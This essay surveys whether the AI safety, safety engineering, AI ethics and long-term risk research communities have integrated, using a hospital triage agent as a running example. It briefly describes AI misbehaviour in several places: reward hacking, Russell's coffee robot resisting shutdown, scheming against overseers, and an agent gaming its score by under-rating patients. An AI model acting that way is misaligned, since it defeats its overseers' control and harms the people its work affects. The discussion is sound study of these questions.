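# Have the research communities working on AI safety integrated?

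## Which communities work on AI safety, and what would it mean for them to integrate?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It took shape as a field in the mid-2010s, as companies and public bodies began to put machine learning to practical use. The people who work on it come from machine learning, aircraft and reactor engineering, ethics, public policy, and a movement concerned with human extinction. They read different papers and accept different kinds of evidence, and many have known little about each other's work. Whether that has changed also matters outside universities, because governments and companies seek advice from "safety researchers" and have to decide who counts as one.

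There is no settled definition of AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which people use the term. The broadest covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, whether it studies biased software or runaway superintelligence. A narrower use covers only catastrophes that future systems might cause. A third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and includes only projects that use that discipline's methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest use, partly because a field's borders affect who works with whom and which experts policymakers hear. But even their definition leaves out some researchers, such as those who study whether a company or a state has the right to make a decision by algorithm. These researchers are concerned with legitimacy, and they can find a decision wrong even when nobody can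 measure a harm.

### Four communities

Machine learning safety is technical work on making trained models robust, interpretable and aligned with the goals people intended for them. Its best-known early agenda is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. As Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tell it, that paper took worries that had belonged mostly to philosophers and turned them into five research problems:

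- negative side effects
- reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task
- scalable oversight, meaning supervision of work that people cannot easily check
- safe exploration
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning inputs unlike the training data

This community mostly treats safety as a property of a model. Its evidence is mostly experimental, such as a benchmark score or the success rate of an attack. Researchers send their papers to the large machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR), often after posting a preprint.

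Safety engineering is much older. Its practitioners find and control hazards in aircraft, reactors, vehicles and other systems. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. One branch, system safety, treats safety as a property of a whole system of people, organisations and machines. Its best-known figure, Nancy Leveson, defines it as "the management of hazards". Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on her work to argue that AI researchers keep confusing safety with reliability. A model that gives the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time can still be part of an unsafe system if staff have no time to read its answers, and an unreliable part can be harmless if something else catches its faults. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of what AI researchers could learn from past disasters, similarly argues that most AI safety research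 tries to improve a component, while safety also depends on incentives, rushed schedules and the rest of the organisation.

Safety engineers ultimately want to see an argument that a system is safe. The standard form is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as setting out why a system is acceptably safe in a given context and what evidence supports each step. Test results go into a safety case but cannot replace it, since somebody still has to argue that the tests resembled real use. Engineers call the work of producing such evidence assurance. Their work appears in journals such as *Safety Science*, in technical standards, and in files that companies give to regulators. Many of those files never become public, which may be one reason so few outsiders read this literature.

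The AI ethics community studies fairness, accountability, power and the present harms of AI. Roytburg and Miller trace its roots to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape one another. Its main conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) links their rise to the period when researchers and policymakers were drafting high-level principles for AI. Policy researchers still share much of the community's vocabulary. Ethics researchers are likely to trace a model's failure to old institutional inequities that the model has learned, whereas machine learning safety researchers trace it to a badly specified objective. The ethics community's evidence consists of audits of deployed systems, measured gaps between groups, and testimony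 from the people affected. Some in the community distrust the word "safety". One reason, given in *AI Safety* (2024), is that the word draws attention to visible harm, while people whom a model quietly disadvantages may never find out.

The long-term risk community is concerned with catastrophic or existential harm (human extinction, or the permanent loss of control over our future) from very capable AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom then popularised the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that pursues a trivial goal at the expense of everything else. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. Coefficient Giving, a funder with ties to that movement,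 has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

Because human extinction can't be tested directly, this community has relied on conceptual argument and forecasting, and increasingly on experiments that look for early signs of trouble in current models. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* also lists web forums and prize competitions among the ways the community produces and spreads ideas. Much of the writing appears as preprints or on two forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The usual justification is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, has collected other reasons from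 researchers outside academia, including "We don't know how to write ML papers."

### Where they overlap

Many people belong to two of these communities, and machine learning safety and long-term risk are the hardest to separate. People with long-term concerns do much of the work in machine learning safety, but their papers do not always mention those concerns. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that most work that might bear on existential safety also bears on smaller problems, which authors find easier to write about. For example, a method for making a model accept correction can look like ordinary engineering when it is published.

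Much other machine learning safety work has no such motive. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) started from 2,783 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, kept the 383 that met their criteria, and sorted these by the risk each addressed. The largest group covered noise and outliers, such as corrupted inputs and wrong labels. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the topics closest to the long-term community's interests, such as whether an agent will let people correct it and what happens if it can rewrite its own code.

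That ranking deserves somewhat less weight because the search closed on 1 November 2023, used "robust" as a keyword, and left out the forums and most preprints, where long-term researchers tend to publish. The ranking is still good evidence that a large body of safety research exists apart from worries about extinction, but not of what share of the field that research makes up.

Communities can also agree about risk without knowing much about each other's work. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about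 empirical machine learning. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, though, and perhaps ten respondents at most were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship. The other experts' unfamiliarity with safety ideas still looks real, but the survey is very weak evidence that safety researchers know less about machine learning.

Two accounts from the summer of 2020 describe safety engineering as far apart from the other communities. In one of them, *Key Issues In Near-Term AI Safety Research*, Englander (2020) reported that he kept meeting AI safety researchers who knew the neighbouring computer science well but had not heard of closely related work on assurance, which went by other names, such as "assured autonomy" and "testing, evaluation, verification and validation". He described the assurance community as much larger and more established than the AI safety community,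 and said that each had neglected the other.

A month later Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked on York's programme for assuring autonomous systems, published a post on the University of York's site, *A tale of two research communities* (2020). He wrote that the two communities meant different things by "AI safety". Assurance researchers set requirements for a system and gathered evidence that it met them, usually for technology already in use or nearly so. The longtermists asked how to give acceptable goals to a machine smarter than people. Ward borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

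Even shared words caused trouble. In the engineering half of Ward's post, "assurance" means evidence that a system meets its requirements, but in a scheme he quotes from the AI company DeepMind, it means monitoring and controlling a system while it runs. An engineer and a DeepMind researcher could have agreed that assurance mattered while meaning different work.

Both accounts are now dated, and each rests on one person's experience of the field. Since then, at least the vocabulary has spread. Dobbe notes that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, by 96 experts, points to system safety approaches. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have adopted the term "safety case". Ward's map also largely left out ethics, fairness and privacy, which he mentioned only at the end as matters that would need other collaborators. The ethics and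 long-term communities separately disagreed over whether concern about distant catastrophes distracts from present harms.

### One hospital queue, four questions

Suppose a crowded public hospital uses an AI agent, a language model that can act through software as well as answer questions, to manage its waiting room. The agent reads each patient's symptoms and records, rates the urgency, assigns a doctor and reorders the queue through the day. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) reports a test of a similar triage agent with 21 software tools. The test used past records from a remote monitoring service and did not affect anyone's care.

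Gupta, Kumar and Dang (2026), in *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, went further and simulated the whole queue. They modelled a district hospital in Jabalpur, India, with six doctors and 368 synthetic patients, and ran it 30 times under each of three systems. One took patients in order of arrival. Another applied fixed triage rules once, at registration. The third was the agent, which also read medical histories and checked every five minutes for patients who were getting worse. Average waits, in minutes, came out like this:

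| Urgency | Order of arrival | Fixed rules | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 36.1 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| High | 31.8 | 1.1 | 52.2 |
| Medium | 32.5 | 9.0 | 102.2 |
| Low | 33.8 | 86.0 | 142.4 |

The patients in each row differ between columns because the agent moved many people to a higher urgency level. It had about 25 critical patients where the other systems had 13, and 178 high-urgency patients where they had 36. The runs used a stand-in calibrated to imitate the language model, with a separate check on the real model.

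A machine learning safety researcher would first ask whether the model rates patients correctly, and whether it still does so when the patients or the records change. In the check on the real model, its rating matched the dataset's label for 69 per cent of the patients without a medical history, and was too low for about a quarter of them. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested such a change directly, using examples from one Korean hospital and test patients from another. A language model that could consult similar past cases got 72 per cent right, against 45 per cent for a conventional statistical model. A researcher who ran only these tests would miss the effect on the queue. Even if every one of the agent's upgrades in Jabalpur was correct, there are still six doctors, and high-urgency patients still wait 52 minutes when the usual target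 is 30. With the history and deterioration checks switched off, the average wait for all patients fell from 77 minutes to 28.

A safety engineer would begin by asking which states of the hospital could hurt someone and how the hospital gets out of them. One hazard is that a patient deteriorates in the low-priority queue while the staff assume the agent is watching. Using STPA, a method from system safety, the engineer would trace that hazard through the instructions that pass between agent, nurse and doctor. The same approach reveals a problem with Gupta and colleagues' recommendation that a senior nurse confirm every critical and high rating. The nurse would have to confirm ratings for about 203 patients in a six-hour session, or roughly one every two minutes, presumably alongside other work, and may well start approving everything. But hazard analysis starts from a list of losses that somebody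 has to write. If the list includes death and injury but not unequal waiting, the engineer can approve an agent that keeps the same people waiting every day.

An ethics researcher would start by asking who waits longest and who decided that they should. Low-urgency patients wait 142 minutes under the agent, compared with 34 when patients are seen in order of arrival, and Gupta and colleagues point out that many such patients in India are elderly or live on daily wages. Better predictions would not necessarily make waiting times more equal. In *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) studied American scheduling software that accurately predicts that Black patients are more likely to miss appointments, and then gives them the slots with the longest waits. Changing what the scheduler minimises removed the disparity and kept accuracy comparable.

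Triage ratings can also shift with a patient's identity. Lee and colleagues changed only the sex and race in otherwise identical cases and found that ratings differed by sex, more so in some racial groups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 social variations. The models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times more often than for other patients. This kind of audit would miss an agent that fails every group equally when the records system goes down.

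A long-term risk researcher would ask what goal the agent is actually pursuing, and whether staff could take back control of the queue from a more capable version. An agent scored on the share of critical patients seen within ten minutes could raise its score by rating fewer patients critical. This did not happen in the Jabalpur simulation, but it would be a more serious worry if thousands of hospitals ran the same model and had lost the staff who could manage a queue by hand. This researcher might overlook a simpler comparison that a hospital would want first. Fixed rules got every patient they rated critical to a doctor within ten minutes, while the agent did so for 94.2 per cent of the larger group it rated critical.

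Acting on one answer can also affect the others. Moving hidden emergencies up the queue lengthens the waits that the ethics researcher is counting. Changing the scheduler's objective to make waits fairer alters the system that the engineer analysed, so she has to repeat the analysis. Four separate reports, even if each were competent, would leave nobody responsible for the trade-offs.

### Five levels of integration

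People who say that the fields have or have not integrated often mean different things by "integrated". We can distinguish five levels of integration, each with a sign that an outsider could check.

| Level | What the communities share | An observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Venues | Conferences, journals, forums | One conference programme includes papers from two communities |
| Authors | Joint work | Links cross the border in a co-authorship network, a map in which researchers are points and joint papers are the links between them |
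| Problems | The questions they try to answer | Papers from one community build on the other's work on the same failure |
| Methods | Techniques and standards of evidence | A model developer publishes a hazard analysis that safety engineers accept as competent |
| Decisions | Influence over what people build, release, fund or regulate | A release or a rule changes, and the written reasons cite evidence from more than one community |

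Success on one row of the table does not bring success on the next, because each row requires something different from different people. A shared venue mostly takes effort from its organisers. Participants can still sit in separate rooms, which *Studying People to Study AI* describes with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's phrase "compartmentalized coexistence". Roytburg and Miller looked at twelve conferences, including large general ones open to both safety and ethics papers, and still found that over four-fifths of collaborations stayed within one side or the other. Writing together takes researchers' time, and the resulting paper may address one side's problem and merely list a co-author from the other.

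Two groups can also work on the same topic but ask different questions about it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared 3,555 papers and found that ethics and safety researchers both worry about transparency. But a patient who wants to challenge her place in a queue needs a different kind of explanation from an engineer who wants to predict a model's next error, and progress on one kind may do little for the other.

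Sharing methods is probably hardest for researchers, because they have to accept evidence their training taught them to discount. A safety case can look like paperwork to someone used to benchmarks, while a safety engineer sees a benchmark score as one piece of evidence for an argument that nobody has made yet. Finally, researchers don't make most of the decisions. A hospital board or a ministry does, with little money or time, and it can commission an excellent joint study and then ignore it.

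The levels also don't have to occur in order. A company can adopt the safety case from a handbook without meeting a safety engineer, and a government can appoint people from all four communities to one panel even if no two of its members have written a paper together.

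## Why did AI ethics and long-term AI safety grow apart?

The AI ethics and long-term risk communities formed separately around the mid-2010s, rather than splitting from a single field. They drew on different books and had different worries, and for several years most of their members could ignore each other. They began to quarrel openly in 2023. By then each side had its own funders, places to publish and idea of a good paper, so a dispute over one open letter quickly became personal, with each side questioning what sort of people the others were.

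### Different books

The fear that machines might escape our control is older than either community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "the dominance of the machine". Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave that fear its modern form, and the paperclip maximiser is the best-known example.

That picture carried over into engineering. Roytburg and Miller match several of the research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to earlier philosophical ideas: negative side effects to the paperclip thought experiment, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive goal-seeking, and scalable oversight to Bostrom's question of how people could supervise a superintelligence. A student who had read no philosophy could still end up working on the philosophers' question of how to make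 a system do what its designers meant.

The ethics community's best-known text on language models is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, usually called *Stochastic Parrots*, which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors presented at FAccT in 2021. It warned about the costs and biases of ever larger language models, and about how easily people mistake fluent text for understanding. Gebru had already lost her job at Google, and MIT Technology Review ran a headline calling *Stochastic Parrots* "the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google". Someone who learned the subject from that episode would tend to look first at the company, whereas Bostrom's readers start with the machine. The two communities also ask different questions about "alignment". According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers want to know whose values and interests a system's objective represents before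 they ask whether the system follows it.

### Money and careers

Funding probably did more than differences in reading to keep the two communities apart for a decade. According to Transformer, American federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field turned to donors who already worried about transformative AI. Effective altruists had taken up the cause early and came to dominate its funding.

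A small circle of those donors also funds much of the field's training, including MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. People are often hired through the same connections. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser with roots in effective altruism. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been vetting applicants for his own team, explained the appeal of hiring from within: "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier."

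A newcomer to long-term AI safety could go from a student reading group to a training programme to a research job, with grants from a few like-minded donors at each step, without ever needing the approval of anyone in the ethics community. This could happen even if nobody in AI safety was hostile to ethics research.

The ethics community had no comparable career ladder. Its members mostly held university posts, and some worked in teams inside technology companies, which could close those teams. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* reported in spring 2023 that technology platforms were cutting their AI ethics staff. Universities weren't always welcoming either. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), three researchers describe feeling alienated from computational AI research and finding a more congenial group of technology critics around Stanford's Graduate School of Education.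 There they held a reading group on a paper by Gebru and Émile Torres about the ideologies behind AI. This is only three people's experience, but it shows the ethics side also forming its own supportive groups and reading lists.

### Publishing and evidence

Both communities had trouble with mainstream computer science. Until quite recently, most academics considered alignment "very fringe", as David Krueger told Transformer, and the long-term risk community responded by building its own forums. The AI Alignment Forum, the more selective one, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment for a living is not enough to get in.

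Critics of the AI industry also struggled to get published. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited a special issue of the journal First Monday, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), partly to publish papers that computing venues had rejected. Metcalf told the podcast host Justin Hendrix, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that earlier reviewers' comments had amounted to "don't name power". Burrell said the contributors also reviewed one another's work. This was a reasonable way to rescue rejected papers, but, as on the forums, the reviewers mostly accept premises that an outsider would question.

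Working apart causes practical problems. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, complained to Transformer's reporter that newcomers from AI safety skip mainstream venues and "reinvent" existing methods. The same article quotes a group of sceptical researchers who compare studies of scheming (an AI secretly working against its overseers) with the ape language research of fifty years ago, when hopeful investigators read too much into what the animals did. The sceptics take the risk of scheming seriously and want stricter evidence for it.

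The communities also disagree about the value of evidence from people. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The technical researchers tended to value interviews, surveys and behavioural experiments less than others did, and they collaborated across disciplines less often. However, several technical interviewees complained about reducing harm to a number. "People have this obsession with a single metric," one interviewee said. Most respondents came through a conference that deliberately mixes the two communities, so the gap may well be wider among people who never attend such events.

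### Ahmed's study of the safety community

The most detailed outside account of how the long-term risk community works is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published in the First Monday issue. They studied how the community sustains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational habits by analysing its online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes their work as an ethnography, a study based on observing a group's practices.

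They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) and students of existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. In their account, recruiting and research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus club, joins the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading forum papers about making those models safer. Eventually the student notices that the same community also shapes what journalists and ministers think about AI. Members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the group a steady influence on public debate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also notes the study's observation that the community relies heavily on trust and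 reputation, which speeds up work but risks everyone making the same mistake.

Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund. Some of the money paid to release computer science professors from a semester's teaching. Ahmed said they saw it as an ordinary grant and didn't ask about "the ideological project behind this money". She also described forum posts that advised people to play down a project's links with effective altruism. FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but the community kept growing.

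The study deliberately leaves the ethics community largely aside, so it can't show whether long-term risk researchers are more closed than ethics researchers, or than researchers in any young field. Ahmed is also a party to the dispute, since she argues that policymakers waste time on speculative risks. Still, the study's description of a tight network of friends, funders and colleagues is probably about right, because Transformer, an outlet that depends on Coefficient Giving's money, describes much the same network.

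### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, independent experts would write safety rules that outside auditors could enforce. The letter eventually collected almost 32,000 signatures.

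The letter cited a dozen works to support its opening claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. The list was alphabetical, so *Stochastic Parrots* came first, just above *Superintelligence*. The citation galled the researchers who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, because they had warned against describing language models in such terms. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that one of them, Margaret Mitchell, who had once overseen ethical AI research at Google, criticised the letter. It also reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

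Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) formally replied to the letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed its sensible proposals. They listed harms they thought the letter had missed: companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media that spreads prejudice and damages public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They asked for laws that would make developers disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and the moderators who filter disturbing outputs, to have a say.

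The two documents agree on more than their tone suggests. Both call for ways to mark synthetic media and for companies to answer for the harm their systems cause, and both object to unelected technology leaders deciding these matters alone. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms", which is somewhat too strong, since the letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs. But it presents these as things society might let machines do in future, and it never mentions the workers. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on the same day as the reply, that it wasn't asking for a halt to all AI research or to systems already on the market, which would have confirmed the problem for anyone whose complaint was about those systems.

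Roytburg and Miller count broad support for the moratorium as a sign that safety and ethics researchers share a basic critique of the industry. That claim is hard to apply to the four researchers who wrote the reply, because they thought the letter had the wrong target. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas say the exchange drew wider attention to the tension between the communities. They argue that the picture of two opposed camps is inaccurate in many ways, but that belief in it still affects who trusts whom.

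### The critique of the ideologies

Gebru and Torres later developed a theoretical basis for this distrust in their paper for the First Monday issue, which coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope that technology will remake human beings or carry their descendants into space. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they present the paper as an answer to why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability across most tasks. They trace the values behind that goal to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which hoped to breed better people.

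Torres, who spent ten years in these circles and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that profit only partly explains the AI race. Large companies invested for profit, Torres said, but the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had absorbed the idea that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction. Torres also argued that the usual definition of existential risk is misleading because it covers any event that prevents a glorious posthuman future. Under that definition, humanity could survive in good health and still suffer an existential catastrophe. Gebru and Torres concede that many employees of AI companies reject this vision of the future or have never heard of it.

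In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. The movements it groups together do overlap, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom would fit most of them. But the label is supposed to explain why people race to build AGI, and it also covers people who want to stop them. The Future of Life Institute, which Gebru and colleagues call a longtermist organisation, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Torres replies that even the most pessimistic of these people want AGI eventually and just think we aren't ready. The statement is consistent with that, because it would allow the ban to end once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Even so, a label that covers both the people racing to build AGI and the people trying to stop them can't explain much about why anyone is racing.

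The critique is right that several founders came from this milieu. Torres also claims that without these ideologies we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI. That is much harder to support, because computer scientists have wanted generally intelligent machines since the 1950s. An idea's origins also don't determine whether it is true, and a misaligned system that killed everyone would be a disaster under any definition of humanity.

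The moral accusation affected relations between the communities more than the history did. Co-authors often disagree about research priorities, but it is much harder to write a paper with people whose project you have linked to eugenics, or who have linked yours to it.

### Are ethics recommendations too vague to build?

Safety researchers also have complaints about ethics research. Roytburg and Miller call the main one the scoping argument. An engineer training a model needs to know what to change in the data, the objective or the tests, and a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may not tell her. On this view, ethics researchers describe social problems well but not in terms a developer could act on.

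Ahmed rejects this. She told Hendrix that researchers have already proposed many solutions to present harms, and that these can be tried out and measured, unlike proposals about imagined future systems. The demands in the *Stochastic Parrots* authors' statement are specific enough to check, such as the demand that companies disclose their training data. But a regulator or a chief executive has to act on that demand, and no engineer can meet it by adjusting a model. Part of the scoping argument therefore rests on an assumption about who the recommendations are for. Burrell pointed to a European example, the provision of the General Data Protection Regulation that lets people who object to an automated decision have a person review it. In the crowded hospital, a patient's right to challenge her place in the queue would work similarly. It would require staff time, which better model training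 would not supply.

Ethics researchers have also tried doing what the engineers ask. Work on algorithmic fairness turned a moral idea into quantities that a programmer can compute. Burrell's concern is that nearly every question became one about distributing some resource evenly, and researchers stopped asking one she thinks more basic, whether a machine should be making the decision at all.

The scoping argument also applies to the safety researchers who make it. Nobody has a precise definition of a model that is aligned with human values, and Roytburg and Miller note that safety researchers often use benchmarks and attack tests in place of one. Some critics call the result "safetywashing". The argument is a fair criticism of particular papers that end in a vague appeal, but it is a weak reason to ignore a whole community.

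### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction argument has done the most damage to relations between the communities. In Roytburg and Miller's summary, long-term researchers draw limited money, talent and attention towards unlikely catastrophes and away from harms that marginalised people suffer now, so equality has to wait. Gebru and colleagues also argue that talk of powerful digital minds makes the machine look like the one acting, when the people who built it are accountable. Their description of such minds as "imaginary" has held up less well than their demands, given how much more capable models have become since 2023.

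The journal *Nature* made a similar argument that June in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to study extinction risk, but it doesn't show whether attention to that risk leaves less for other people's concerns.

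*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes one version of the causal claim, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. This requires the talk to cause the investment and the investment to cause neglect. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the first step, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. Erich Grunewald's post *Attention on existential risk from AI* argues that attention to extinction has probably not taken resources from work on current harms.

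In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the dispute on the public. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

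Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter. In the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. The extinction headlines did raise the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of the immediate harms should have fallen. The extinction headlines changed those ratings as follows:

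| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

With 69 registered hypotheses, some results will look significant by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi also reported figures that correct for this. After the correction, only the rise in the first study remains clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. The third study found no fall, although it had more participants than the second and asked each of them to rate every statement rather than one of each kind. The paper's title slightly overstates these results, but the best reading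 is that extinction headlines do little or nothing to reduce people's concern about present harms.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work at advocacy and campaign organisations, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If the public responds weakly to warnings of extinction, those warnings are unlikely to distract people badly.

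Some readers drew broader conclusions from the experiments than the results support. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites them against the general charge that extinction risk distracts from immediate harms, and concludes that "the claim simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich only that debate over distant dangers does not "automatically" crowd out awareness of current ones. Her participants answered questions soon after reading five headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. They could also rate every risk as worrying, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliamentary committee with limited time has to prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving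 open whether funding, expertise and regulation are diverted.

The funding data are too thin to show that concern about extinction has diverted money from ethics research. Coefficient Giving's $205 million since January 2024 shows that one donor can support a large part of the long-term risk community. There seems to be no comparable total for ethics research, and even a large difference between the two sums wouldn't show diversion, because that depends on what the donors would have funded otherwise. Many effective altruists gave to AI safety because they feared extinction, and without that fear they might have bought malaria nets. The cuts to company ethics teams in 2023 are better evidence for the argument, but technology companies were laying off other staff too, and nobody has shown that the savings went to research on extinction.

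The critics have a stronger case about policymakers' time, which is harder to expand. Metcalf told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships that place people in Congress, and asked, "How much oxygen is that taking up?" Hendrix recalled that at one of Senator Chuck Schumer's AI forums, the senator asked each guest to estimate the probability of doom, which took time that could have gone to something else. But legislators can also resist this focus on doom. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Its list of those issues was cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. It did not include unfair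 treatment by algorithms or the conditions of data workers, which the ethics community had been asking about.

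## How often do safety and ethics researchers write papers together?

If distrust has kept safety and ethics researchers apart, they should rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller, of Carnegie Mellon and Emory universities, found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one community. They posted their analysis in December 2025 and published it the following July in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. There is very little to compare their figure with. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, for example, deliberately leaves the study of links between people to sociologists and anthropologists. The divide Roytburg and Miller found is probably real, but their method makes it look wider than it is.

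### Sorting papers and people

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conference series, covering 2020 to 2025. Four cover AI and machine learning in general, and five cover natural language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML (a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning).

To find the relevant papers, they drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". On a test set of 225 papers, the keywords matched 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but with false positive rates of 41 and 56 per cent. So they used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify whether safety or ethics was the main topic of each matching paper, based on its title and abstract. This cut 11,831 candidates to 6,442. Two people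 checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with 109 and 113 of them.

They then scored each paper by its keywords:

score = safety matches ÷ (safety matches + ethics matches)

A paper with a score of 1 counts as pure safety, one with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. Suppose a team of doctors tested their hospital's triage agent, and their abstract mentioned distributional shift, red teaming and group fairness. Their paper would score two-thirds and count as mixed, even if the team had no contact with either community. Each author gets a score in the same way, from all their papers combined.

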